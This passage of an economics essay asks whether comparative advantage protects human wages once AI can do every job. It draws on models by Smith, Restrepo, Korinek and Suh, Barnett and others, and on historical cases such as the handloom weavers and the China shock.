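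Historians still disagree about whether this was a fair trade. Several, including William Kahrl and Marc Reisner, describe an unequal struggle in which a rich, powerful city destroyed the valley's farm economy. Others put more weight on the valley's limited prospects and the growth the water allowed in Los Angeles. *The Myth of Owens Valley* (Libecap, 2005) rejects the popular story that the city stole the water, and Libecap's research finds that landowners in both places gained.

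They also disagree about why the federal government cancelled an irrigation project in 1907 that would have improved the valley's soil and water supply. Residents believed that Los Angeles had used its influence to stop it, while more recent research points to a shortage of money and better sites elsewhere. If the residents were right, the owners were free to choose between selling and farming, but only after the city had made farming less attractive.

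Libecap's finding is about people who had land to sell. Farmhands who owned nothing and shopkeepers who rented their premises received none of the money, although both might have lost their living when the farms closed. (The city began buying town properties in 1931, which helped those who owned them.) The landowners could therefore have made a good bargain even if the sales ruined other people in the valley.

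The higher bidder doesn't always win, even when the sale would be legal. When Libecap was writing, San Diego had offered $225 an acre-foot (about 325,000 gallons) for water that farmers in California's Imperial Valley were using for $15.50. Near Marana in Arizona, water cost farmers about $25 an acre-foot and urban users $200. Yet farms had 70 to 75% of the water in the American West. Transfers are slow and controversial, partly because people in rural areas remember Owens Valley.

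These prices cast doubt on one of Smith's own examples of markets sending local resources to rich people far away. He cites farms that use so much of the Colorado River that nearby households sometimes run short of water. But the Imperial Valley's farms got their Colorado River water through long-standing legal rights, not by outbidding the cities, and they were paying about a fifteenth of what San Diego had offered. His other example, an Indian famine in the late 1800s that cash crops are thought to have made worse, is closer to the acre example, because land that could have fed local people was growing crops for buyers elsewhere.

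## Find out whether the stronger party can be multiplied

In the bread-and-cloth example, the stronger party has 100 hours and can't get any more. It buys bread because baking would take time away from weaving. But if the stronger party is a machine, its owner can respond to a shortage of bread by building another machine. How much the weaker party can earn then depends on what the extra machine costs.

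### Smith's doctor

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith imagines that an AI can use a certain amount of computing power to do either an hour of a doctor's work, worth $1,000, or electrical engineering worth $2,000. An hour of a human doctor's work is worth only $200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees patients, they produce $2,200 in total. If the AI sees the patients, they produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can make elsewhere, which Smith assumes is much less than $200. So the human should see the patients, even though the AI is five times better at it.

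Smith thinks the doctor's pay could even rise. If AI raised the average income to $10 million a year, people might happily pay $2,000 for an appointment or $300 for a haircut.

The argument requires a limit on AI, such as scarce computing power, that does not apply to people. Smith stressed this condition when he reposted the essay in 2026, and said the essay could be read as a case for legal limits on data centres.

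Smith had already accepted the condition in private emails from March 2024, which Newman published in *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asked why anyone who wanted only to maximise wealth would feed and house people instead of building more chip factories. The two agreed that people would have plenty of work if nature or the law limited the supply of AI, and that without such a limit, many could become very poor unless they received a share of the wealth. Smith added that this applies only if AI can replace every human skill.

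### A ceiling on the doctor's fee

If engineering firms will pay $2,000 for the computing power, a clinic has to pay $2,000 for it too. Suppose five human appointments do as much good as one AI appointment. The clinic then won't pay a person more than a fifth of the computing price for each appointment, because five of them would cost more than the AI. At $2,000, that limit is $400. The doctor's appointment is worth only $200, so the limit makes no difference to her. But if the price of computing power falls to $100, she can charge at most $20, and at $1 she can charge 20 cents. (This is Hendrickson's rule from the first section, solved for the wage.)

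She is as skilled as before and may still have a comparative advantage in medicine. Her fee has fallen because her competitor got cheaper.

The ceiling may even be too high, because five mediocre appointments may not be worth as much as one excellent one. A patient who needs a single appointment gains $900 by paying $100 for an AI appointment worth $1,000. The same patient gains only $200 from the human doctor's appointment, even if it is free. Newman makes a similar objection in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. He doubts that patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and he points out that an AI could often finish a job in less time than it takes to explain the job to a person.

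A team of people may be worth more than the sum of its members, which would raise the ceiling. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives an example with six coders who write badly. Customers want more than the six can produce, so each coder earns 1.49 units, about six times the 0.25 they could get outside the market. When six writers who code badly join them, each group makes up for the other's weakness, and each of the twelve earns 4.13. The paper also shows that such teams can outperform an AI that is better than the average person.

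In the model, human skill commands a premium because its supply is fixed. Anyone can copy an AI's skill for the price of the computing power, which removes the premium. The advantage of combining different people also disappears if the AI is better than each of them at everything, as the stronger party is here.

### Whether abundance makes computing power cheaper

One of Smith's readers objected that AI would keep getting cheaper, as chips and solar panels have. Smith replied that his argument would hold however abundant AI became, because more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI. That demand raises the value of AI's best uses, so society gives up more when it uses AI for anything else.

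AI has an opportunity cost as long as somebody has to choose where to use it, but that cost could be very low. It depends on the value of the best job that nobody has yet given to an AI. Once AIs are doing all the engineering worth $2,000, the best remaining job might be worth $100, so using an AI in the clinic would give up only $100.

If computing power sells for $2,000 and costs $100 to supply, anyone who supplies more of it makes a profit of $1,900. Even if growing wealth keeps creating $2,000 jobs, firms will keep building until a lower price or a higher cost eliminates that profit.

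Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, describes this as a conflict between two well-supported principles. When the population grows, people find new things to do, so labour keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured product grows, its price may rise at first, but it eventually falls again as producers expand. An AI that can do any job is both a worker and a manufactured product, so the two principles lead to opposite conclusions about whether its labour will keep its value.

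Byrnes explains that if demand for socks quadrupled overnight, socks would be expensive for a few weeks or months, until new factories brought the price back down. With AI, demand and supply would both keep growing until solar cells and factories covered the Earth, and the price along the way would depend on which grew faster. Byrnes also imagines a witch whose spell destroys almost every computer chip and allows only one new chip a day. Computing power would then sell for the most that anybody could earn with it, and Smith would be right. Byrnes expects the price to end up low, but thinks that people who agree with him have to argue for that conclusion.

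Smith offers a reason why costs might stay high. Under a regularity called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But the cost of a calculation can fall even as factories become more expensive. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) cites Moore's law, by which the performance of leading chips doubles about every two years. If a new factory makes as many chips as one built four years earlier, it costs twice as much but supplies four times the computing power. When Newman asked whether the world would simply build more factories, or keep building the previous kind, Smith agreed that it would.

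Smith's argument is strongest in the short run. Korinek and Suh suggest that computing power may earn very high returns at first, perhaps for a long time, until investors have built enough of it to bring its return down to that of other capital. A commenter on *What about the horses* says that people who argue from comparative advantage tend to assume a fixed number of workers. That assumption is reasonable for people over a few years, but the supply of machines can grow much faster.

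### An hour's work measured in energy

A worker may still be able to live on a falling dollar wage if the cost of living falls too, so it helps to measure both in energy. Suppose running a machine for an hour takes 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh), including a share of the energy needed to build and maintain it, and in that hour it turns flour into 1,000 loaves. Turning flour into one loaf then takes 0.01 kWh.

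A woman who makes one loaf an hour can't charge more for her work than a machine's owner would, so an hour's pay buys at most 0.01 kWh. Her body uses about 0.1 kWh an hour, including when she isn't working. Her pay for an eight-hour day buys at most 0.08 kWh, but her body uses about 30 times that, 2.4 kWh, in 24 hours.

She still has a comparative advantage in baking. If the machine can weave 2,000 yards of cloth an hour, weaving each yard takes 0.005 kWh, and she would earn only half as much in an hour at the loom as in an hour at the oven.

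The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Anyone can build more machines at the same cost, and their owners compete on price.
- Customers won't pay extra for bread made by a person.
- Energy costs the same as food or electricity. This probably flatters her wage, since food usually costs more.
- Somebody else owns the flour. If she had her own grain, she could eat the loaf, which contains far more than 0.1 kWh. The lower limit that the theorem sets on her income would then protect her.

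A limit on the number of machines would help her, as Smith argues, because their owners could charge more than the 10 kWh that an hour of machine time costs them. But they would have to charge 300 kWh an hour, 30 times their cost, for eight hours of baking to earn her the energy her body uses in a day.

### What happens when computing power can do every job

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out the consequences for a whole economy. He defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the knowledge of how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power. He also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit. (Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.)

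Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, must keep increasing for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, perhaps including the arts and hospitality, can stay at the same level while everything else grows. He finds that AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

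Restrepo notes that Ricardo's theory allows for this, since a much larger country may go on making both goods, as the stronger party does when it keeps baking. Comparative advantage might suggest instead that AI should do some of the bottleneck work and leave the rest to people. But suppose people made all the deliveries and AI did everything else. Computing power would keep growing while the number of drivers stayed the same, so goods would pile up in warehouses. It would then be worth moving some computing power into deliveries.

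Restrepo's model has many skills, but with only one skill and only bottleneck work, output eventually becomes

*Y = A (Q + cH)*

Here *Q* is the amount of computing power, *H* is the number of workers, *c* is the computing power needed to replace one worker, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. An extra worker adds as much output as *c* extra units of computing power, so the wage is *A* times *c*.

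Suppose it takes 5 units of computing power to replace a worker, and each unit produces $20 of output. The wage is then $100, however much computing power there is. If there are 100 workers and 500 units of computing power, wages make up half of all income. With 499,500 units, they make up 0.1%. People in supplementary jobs earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise it would be profitable to automate those jobs too.

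Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. By that measure, the computers are equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, far fewer than the billions of people alive. But one estimate is that computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make labour's share of income negligible.

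Restrepo also proves that total wages are at least as high as they were before AGI, even though labor's share shrinks. If a small representative group of workers moved into a zone without AI, they would produce what they used to. This move couldn't raise total output if the economy was already using everyone efficiently, so the group must have been contributing at least as much outside the zone as it would inside, and in competitive markets workers are paid what they contribute.

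The result concerns workers as a whole, so some may still lose. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would need land and energy, and AI might outbid it for them, as the stronger party outbid the tenant farmer for his acres. Restrepo thinks the harm would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even without that expansion, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce inputs would still rise, but that wouldn't help people who own none of those inputs.

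How workers fare along the way depends on what is holding AI back. If the software exists but computing power is scarce, wages adjust gradually and total wages keep rising. If computing power is plentiful but the software doesn't exist yet, a breakthrough can transform a job almost overnight. When AI learns the last task that a group of workers can do, their pay drops at once to the cost of the computing power that replaces them.

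*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that Restrepo overlooks the cost of having people verify AI output. In its model, unchecked AI work can look valuable while damaging the economy, so growth depends on human oversight as well as computing power. Restrepo's definition of AGI implies that machines could eventually do the checking too, so the disagreement is partly about whether AI will ever meet his definition.

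### Physical work that costs too much to automate

Another possible exception is physical work. Moravec's paradox is that computers need little computing power for logic but a great deal for seeing, moving and handling objects, which people find easy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) shows that if machines can never do some essential physical task, labour can keep a fixed share of income. Wages would then grow with the economy, however much computing power there was.

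In his numerical example, an hour of physical work takes 10 million times as much computing power to replace as an hour of mental work, and computing power grows by 22% a year. It is enough to automate mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Labour's share of income falls from 100% to 50%, and eventually towards zero. Bara puts it at zero by year 100, though Restrepo's formula would still give about 17% then.

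Restrepo's model lets the cost of automation vary from task to task, although Bara says it assumes all work is equally costly to automate. The long-run result changes if some essential work can never be automated, or if computing power eventually stops growing. If physical work is only very expensive to automate, the protection is temporary, and its length depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. If computing power doubled every year, the protection in the example would last about 27 years instead of 92.

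### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh also model an economy in which machines can do more and more tasks, but they allow for investment in all kinds of capital. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. Producing anything takes a combination of tasks, so as long as machines can't do some of them, the people who can do them are valuable.

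Automation has two opposing effects on wages. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the remaining human tasks. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes their labor less scarce. At first the gain in productivity is larger and wages rise, but later the crowding has the larger effect and wages fall.

Labour stops being scarce once machines can do a share of tasks equal to

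*K / (K + L)*

where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. With equal amounts of each, that happens when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, it happens at about 91%. In an illustration of the second case, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards fall by about 85%. After that, a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital.

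More investment delays the fall, because workers remain scarce for longer when there is more capital for them to work with. The outcome therefore depends on whether automation or investment is faster. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, while output grows by about 2% a year |
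| Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Many tasks quickly, but some very slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The first scenario is the hopeful one, but it assumes that every input except labour can be expanded. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives a tenth of total income, wages peak after about ten years. Labour stops being scarce after 25 years, even though there are always some tasks that only people can do.

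The wage collapse in this model doesn't contradict Restrepo's proof that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI, because the two results use different baselines. In the basic version of Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is the same as it would have been if machines couldn't do any tasks, so workers lose only what partial automation had added to their pay. Restrepo's proof also compares wages with those in an economy without computing power, so it doesn't guarantee that wages will stay above today's level. The theorem of comparative advantage has the same weakness, since it compares trade only with autarky.

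Smith himself recommends Korinek and Suh's paper, which he reads as predicting that wages would fall suddenly and steeply, but not to zero, when machines take over the last tasks. The size of the fall is hard to estimate. The model assumes that a unit of labour and a unit of capital do the same amount of any task that machines can do, and we can't learn the real ratio from today's economy because machines can't yet replace people at everything. The simulations therefore can't show whether people could live on the final wage.

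### When land runs short

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that in the long run it probably wouldn't be. His argument depends on returns to scale, or how much output grows when people increase all the inputs they can increase in the same proportion. He starts from a standard formula for output:

*Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ*

Here *L* is labour, *K* is capital, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* are positive and add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs would double output, but the amount of land is fixed. Because AGI can do any job, more AGI counts as more labour. If labour and capital both become *n* times as large while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by *n* to the power of *−c*.

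Suppose *c* is 0.1 and both labour and capital grow a thousandfold. Output becomes about 500 times as large, but the wage falls by half. If *c* is 0.3, the wage falls to about an eighth. Better technology could make up for this. In the first case, it would only have to double output from the same inputs.

Barnett thinks technology may well keep wages up for many years. AI would speed up research, and since the Industrial Revolution innovation has raised wages even as populations grew. But he doesn't think this can last forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more AI will push wages down, as population growth did when farmland was scarce and technology advanced slowly.

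Wages in those earlier economies couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and the survivors became scarcer. Barnett argues that AI would remove this floor. If machines can do all the work, the lowest sustainable wage is the cost of running a machine, which could be much less than the cost of keeping a person alive.

In January 2025, Barnett put the chance that wages would fall below subsistence at roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. These are personal guesses, not outputs of the model. They allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer to deal with people, and a period in which people don't trust AI to make important decisions. The short-run argument is less certain than the long-run one. Wages could also fall early if AI multiplied much faster than the factories and railways it needed, but AI might help to build those faster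 too. Barnett remains broadly optimistic about human welfare because people may have income other than wages.

### The same machines with different returns to scale

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on returns to scale. Suppose machines and people can replace each other completely. If *K* machines each do *A* units of work and *L* people each do *B* units, the total work is *AK + BL*. The wage is the extra output from adding one more person.

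The middle columns of the table show how the wage changes if each person does one unit of work and extra machines raise the total from 100 units to 10,000. The last column shows whether the wage rises or falls if machines can replace people but also make them somewhat more productive.

| Returns to scale | Output | Wage if machines only replace people | If machines also help people |
|---|---|---|---|
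| Decreasing | √(*AK + BL*) | Falls from 0.05 to 0.005 | Could rise or fall |
| Constant | *AK + BL* | Stays at 1 | Rises |
| Increasing | (*AK + BL*)² | Rises from 200 to 20,000 | Rises |

In the first row, output grows tenfold while the amount of work grows a hundredfold. Each extra unit of work adds less than the last because something the formula leaves out, such as land, is scarce, so the wage falls tenfold. In the second row, the ten-thousandth unit of work is worth as much as the hundredth, so extra machines make their owners richer without making workers poorer. Wages could still change when machines first become able to replace people completely, because that changes the formula. Constant returns therefore guarantee that adding more machines doesn't lower wages, but not that wages will be high.

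With constant returns, even a little help from the machines can raise wages a great deal. Suppose output is (√*AK* + √*BL*)², where *AK* is the work done by machines and *BL* is the work done by people, and one person does one unit of work. If machines raise total work from 100 to 10,000, the wage rises from about 11 to about 101, although labour's share of income shrinks.

Which row applies may change over time. Barnett expects increasing returns at first, because more researchers, human or artificial, produce more inventions, and decreasing returns later, when little is left to invent and land or energy is scarce. Natural resources receive a fairly small share of income today, so constant returns may be a good approximation until machines are far more numerous.

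The last column also assumes that all capital is alike, but owners can choose between tools that help people and machines that work alone. Suppose a worker with *t* units of tools produces √*t*, while a unit of capital working alone produces 1. Owners provide tools until the last unit earns the same as it would working alone, so the worker gets 0.25 units of tools and a wage of 0.25. If capital working alone becomes ten times as productive, the worker's tools shrink to 0.0025 units and the wage falls to 0.025. This happens with constant returns to scale, and even if there is more capital than ever, because owners can earn more by using capital alone.

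### When average wages must rise

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) makes the most general case for optimism. It compares economies that differ only in their technology, allowing for any number of goods and many types of worker. It assumes constant returns to scale, competitive markets and a fixed interest rate.

Under these conditions, better technology raises the average wage as long as investment goods, such as machines, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. The extra output has to go to workers or to owners of capital. If machines get cheaper, renting them does too, so the owners of existing machines can't capture the gain. Owners of new machines earn only what those machines add to output, so their income doesn't come at workers' expense. In most data, investment goods have become relatively cheaper.

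The average can rise while many workers lose. But Caselli and Manning also show that at least one type of worker must gain, even if machines become relatively more expensive. If workers can move freely between occupations, all of them gain, because wages in different occupations then have to rise together. (The published version, *Robot arithmetic* (2019), is more cautious, and calls it unlikely that new technology would lower wages for all workers.)

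Caselli and Manning discuss how each assumption could fail. If robots needed a rare mineral, its owners might collect the gains instead of workers, much as landowners do in Barnett's model. Wages could also fall if new technology let firms raise prices further above costs, or if it raised the interest rate, which would make capital more expensive. Caselli and Manning see no obvious reason why technology would raise the interest rate, but they are comparing economies that aren't growing. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, full automation eventually brings growth of 18% a year, and faster growth normally means higher interest rates.

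They also make an exception for robots that are identical to people or better. Their result depends on labour being scarce, and labour is no longer scarce if anyone can manufacture a perfect substitute for it. In their model, wages would then fall to zero, but so would all prices, and they call the result an economy of "total abundance". No economy could reach that point instantly, and their method can't show what workers would live on in the meantime.

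## Check whether displaced workers find other work

The theorem assumes full employment. In the bread-and-cloth example, all 50 of the weaker party's weaving hours become baking hours as soon as trade begins. The theorem is therefore not evidence that workers who lose their jobs will find new ones.

### Idle hours at the loom

Suppose the weaker party stops weaving, but only some of the 50 hours move to the oven. If *f* is the share that moves, the weaker party bakes 50 + 50*f* loaves. It keeps half and trades the rest for cloth at *p* loaves a yard. Its real income, again measured as the square root of loaves times yards, is

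*(25 + 25f) / √p*

Without trade, its real income is 50. Trade leaves it worse off unless

*f ≥ 2√p − 1*

| Price of a yard | Change in real income if all 50 hours find work | Change if none do | Share that must find work to avoid a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a loaf | +100% | 0% | 0% |
| Half a loaf | +41% | −29% | 41% |
| Two-thirds of a loaf | +22% | −39% | 63% |
| 0.9 of a loaf | +5% | −47% | 90% |

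If cloth costs half a loaf a yard, the weaker party must move about 21 of the 50 hours to baking to break even. At 0.9 of a loaf, it must move about 45, because the gain from trade is too small to offset much idleness. If cloth is cheap enough, the weaker party can break even with every weaver out of work, although the weavers would depend entirely on the bakers.

Actual gains from trade are closer to the bottom row than to the top. The earlier estimates for the United States ranged from about 2 to 8% of income. By the same arithmetic, a country that gains 4% from trade would lose the whole gain if trade left just under 4% of its labour permanently idle.

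Temporary idleness can also cause a large loss of income. Suppose all 50 hours go unused for a year and then all are put to work. The weaker party makes up the lost income in about eight and a half months at half a loaf a yard, but takes almost nine years at 0.9 of a loaf.

But instead of standing idle, the weavers could keep weaving and sell each yard for half a loaf, the price of imported cloth. The weaker party would still make 50 loaves and 50 yards, and it could raise its real income by 6% by trading some of the bread. The weavers would be 29% worse off and the bakers 41% better off. So a country can gain from trade even if nobody changes jobs, as long as the workers whose product has become cheaper accept lower pay. The country is in much more danger of losing from trade when something stops their pay from falling.

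### When pay can't fall

In 1974, the economist Richard Brecher worked out how a minimum wage affects trade. His model has two inputs, such as skilled and unskilled labour, and two goods, one of which needs more unskilled labour than the other. If the law sets the unskilled wage above its market level, employers can pay it only when the good that needs more unskilled labour sells for a high price. The good sells for that much only if it is scarce, so some unskilled workers remain unemployed.

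In *Does European Unemployment Prop Up American Wages?* (1996), Davis uses this model to study trade between a Europe with a minimum wage and an America without one. Suppose each has 100 skilled and 200 unskilled workers, and that at Europe's minimum wage employers hire 1.8 unskilled workers for each skilled one. Without trade, Europe has 180 unskilled jobs and 20 unskilled workers unemployed. In America, the unskilled wage falls until all 200 have jobs.

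Trade equalizes the prices of goods in the two places, and so equalizes wages. At the European wage, the 200 skilled workers in the two places together provide work for 360 unskilled workers. The Americans still fill 200 of these jobs, because their wage would fall if any of them were unemployed. That leaves 160 jobs in Europe, where unemployment doubles to 40. American workers now earn the high European wage, but the Europeans get nothing in return for their lost jobs, since goods cost them the same as before. Europe in this model is worse off with trade, which can't happen under the theorem's assumptions.

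Trade can also reduce unemployment. In *Trade-Induced Reduction in Unemployment of a High-Wage Economy*, Brecher and Yu (2021) give the country with the minimum wage a technological lead in the good that needs more labour. If the lead is large enough to outweigh the cost of the higher wage, the country exports that good, and trade creates more jobs than it destroys. *International Welfare and Employment Linkages Arising from Minimum Wages* (Egger, Egger and Markusen, 2009) reaches a similar result from different assumptions, with much of the gain from trade coming from higher employment. A minimum wage therefore removes the guarantee that a country won't lose from trade, but the country may still gain.

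Brecher and Yu note that wage floors can also come from custom or trade unions, and the cost of living can act as one too. When the price of cloth drops from one loaf to half a loaf, the smaller subsistence basket from the earlier calculation gets cheaper, to 0.6 of a loaf, but an hour at the loom earns only 0.5. At any price below two-thirds of a loaf, a weaver who can't learn to bake can't live on weaving.

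This floor is less rigid than a legal one, because a weaver with savings or a working spouse can accept half a loaf. But Brecher and Yu mention that a firm may also not want to cut pay below the level at which it gets the most effort for its money. If hungry weavers work slowly, hiring them at half pay may not save the firm anything.

The country loses output when these weavers stop work, since an hour of weaving is still worth half a loaf. A payment of a tenth of a loaf an hour would keep them weaving. The bakers would give up 5 of their 50 loaves to fund it and still be better off than they were without trade.

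### Why Ricardo changed his mind about machines

In 1821, Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles* to explain why he had been wrong to think that workers displaced by a machine would find other work. He had reasoned that if a machine let stocking makers produce four times as many stockings, but they could sell only twice as many, some of them would have to leave the trade. The capital that had paid their wages would still exist, however, and its owner would use it to employ them at something else.

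In the chapter's main example, Ricardo imagines a capitalist with £20,000. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends the other £13,000 on a year's wages. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine instead. He ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But after he takes his usual £2,000 profit, he has only £5,500 for wages, and more than half the workers lose their jobs.

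From then on, the machine and the remaining workers produce £7,500 of necessities a year, enough to cover the £5,500 in wages and the same £2,000 profit. Ricardo calls the total output gross income, and the part that goes to capitalists and landlords net income. Gross income has halved while net income is unchanged. He had assumed that the two always rose together, so whatever was profitable for the owner would also be good for the workers. He now concluded that workers' hostility to machines was "not founded on prejudice and error".

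Ricardo then qualified this heavily. Inventions usually arrive gradually, and their owners tend to pay for them with new savings rather than with money that had paid wages. Cheaper goods also help owners save, and their new capital employs more people. He warned against discouraging machinery, because capital would then move abroad and employ nobody at home.

Senior accepted that the example was possible but thought it had no practical importance. He pointed out that the workers lose their jobs because of what the machine costs to build, not what it can do. If the capitalist had paid for it out of his profits, wages would have risen. Senior knew of no case in which a machine had reduced a country's total output. He also compared opening a new market to introducing a machine that costs nothing to build or maintain. If that comparison is right, Ricardo's example is a weak argument against trade,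 since a country can import cloth without first diverting half its bakers to another job. The example applies better if the weavers' new jobs require expensive ovens that somebody has to build first.

To make Ricardo's example work, *Ricardo on Machinery* (Freni and Salvadori, 2016) assumes that the machine is useful only on certain land, so the landlords receive the extra output as higher rent. If each worker earns one unit of corn, Ricardo's figures imply that employment falls from 13,000 to 5,500. But all 7,500 lost jobs come back if rents rise by at least 8,250 units of corn and the landlords spend the extra rent on luxuries made entirely by hand. If making the luxuries also takes machinery, employment could still end up lower. How many workers find new jobs therefore depends partly on who receives the gain and what they buy with it.

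The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell objected that displaced workers would drive wages down until it paid to employ them in the old way, so total output could not fall. Samuelson (1988) sided with Ricardo in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*. Ricardo assumed that in the long run the number of workers adjusts until their wage is just enough to live on. If a machine lowers the demand for labour, the population shrinks, and output can shrink with it while rent and interest rise. In Samuelson's version, every remaining worker has a job at the end, so the unemployment rate alone would not show the harm.

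Readers have disagreed about the chapter since it appeared. According to Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, Ricardo's contemporaries Thomas Malthus and J. R. McCulloch read it as support for workers who opposed machines, while John Stuart Mill and the twentieth-century economist John Hicks read it as the answer to those workers. Hollander thinks the text allows both readings, since Ricardo first shows that machines can harm workers and then gives reasons not to worry. The two parts are compatible if the harm comes first and the new capital later, though the later capital does little for workers who can't wait for it.

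### Spinners and weavers

Events may have changed Ricardo's mind more than arguments did. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) point out in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that he rejected a similar argument about machines in 1817, when the economist John Barton sent it to him in a letter. By 1821 he had spent two years in Parliament, during a period of protests by handloom weavers.

The cotton industry was an early example of displaced workers finding other jobs. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by around 1795. Many spinners lost their work, but plentiful, cheap yarn created jobs for weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and people could do it at home, so it attracted thousands of workers, including many former spinners. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that Ricardo formed his early view of machines during these good years for weavers,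 from about 1780 to 1800.

Then machines took over weaving too. Handloom weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, as power looms began to spread. Over a few decades, a smaller number of lower-paid factory workers replaced several hundred thousand well-paid weavers. This time no neighbouring trade was both short of workers and easy to enter. The weavers' wages did adjust, as they should under the theory, but for many years this meant doing the same work for less than half the pay.

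Wages in Britain eventually rose a great deal. By many estimates this took longer than an average working lifetime, and Acemoglu and Johnson date widely shared prosperity to after about 1850. They attribute the delay partly to technology, which created few new kinds of work before the railways, and partly to politics, since workers couldn't vote or legally bargain as a group. The bread-and-cloth example leaves out politics, because it assumes that technology alone determines what a weaver earns.

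### American workers and Chinese imports

The best-known modern evidence comes from the China shock, the rapid growth of American imports from China in the 1990s and 2000s. It is a good test of how quickly workers change jobs in a rich country with a flexible labour market, but it can't show how the less productive country fares, because the United States was the more productive of the two.

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets in the mainland United States by how much Chinese competition their industries faced between 1990 and 2007. Changes in American demand could have affected both imports and jobs, so they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth in imports that came from China itself. Places with more competition lost more manufacturing jobs and had higher unemployment, lower wages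 and more people who had stopped looking for work. They attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment over the period to Chinese competition. In a later study with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they estimated the loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

Comparing places with each other can miss benefits that reach all of them, such as cheaper goods, and it reveals little about jobs in export industries. In 2018, Robert Feenstra and Akira Sasahara, whose work Brecher and Yu cite in support of their own model, estimated the effects of both imports and exports. They found that imports from China reduced demand for American labour by 2.0 million jobs between 1995 and 2011, while growth in American goods exports to the whole world added 3.7 million. When they also counted goods imports from the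 whole world, the net effect of goods trade on labour demand was negative, and the total became positive again only when they included services.

Even if a country gains as many jobs as it loses, the people who lost jobs may not be the ones who get the new ones. Autor, Dorn and Hanson reported in 2021 that the places hit hardest still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019, about nine years after the growth in Chinese competition had levelled off. *Places versus People*, a 2025 study by the same three and two co-authors, used records that follow individual workers. The number of jobs in these places had more than recovered by 2019, but most of the recovery came from young adults and immigrants who took service jobs, many of them badly paid. Few former factory workers moved into the growing industries, and workers who had been in these places from the start did not fully recover their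 lost earnings.

The bread-and-cloth calculation doesn't show whether displaced workers find other work. If 50 weavers lose their jobs and 50 school leavers become bakers, output is the same as if the weavers had learned to bake. The country gets its full gain from trade even if the weavers never work again.

### The case for expecting new work

The usual reason for assuming full employment is that wages adjust until everyone has work, and over long periods most economies have produced new work for displaced workers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Few people in 1940 could have named those jobs in advance, so if we can't name the next new jobs today, that is weak evidence that they won't appear.

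Esposito and Zhang, who work at the AI company micro1, find that new firms were especially important for job growth while computers were spreading. Between 1982 and 1998, firms hiring their first employees added an average of 2.78 million American jobs a year, while existing firms as a group lost almost a million. By 1998, firms that had started hiring in 1978 or later provided 42% of the jobs on company payrolls.

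The losses seem to have come before the gains. In industries more exposed to automation, existing firms were already falling behind by 1982, and new firms had made up little of the difference. By 1998 they may have made up more than half, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The speed of improvement also makes a large difference in Esposito and Zhang's model of AI. A sudden improvement immediately cuts the hours that firms pay for by 4.6%. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about 0.25% and recover after roughly seven years.

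This record is good evidence that economies create new work, but it doesn't establish what the work will pay. The usual defence relies on wages falling far enough for employers to hire everyone, so it can't also show that wages will stay where they were. A country can avoid unemployment if its weavers accept a 29% cut in real income. And if machines can do the new jobs too, the cost of running the machines limits what people can earn in those jobs (see the previous section).

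### David Oks and his critics

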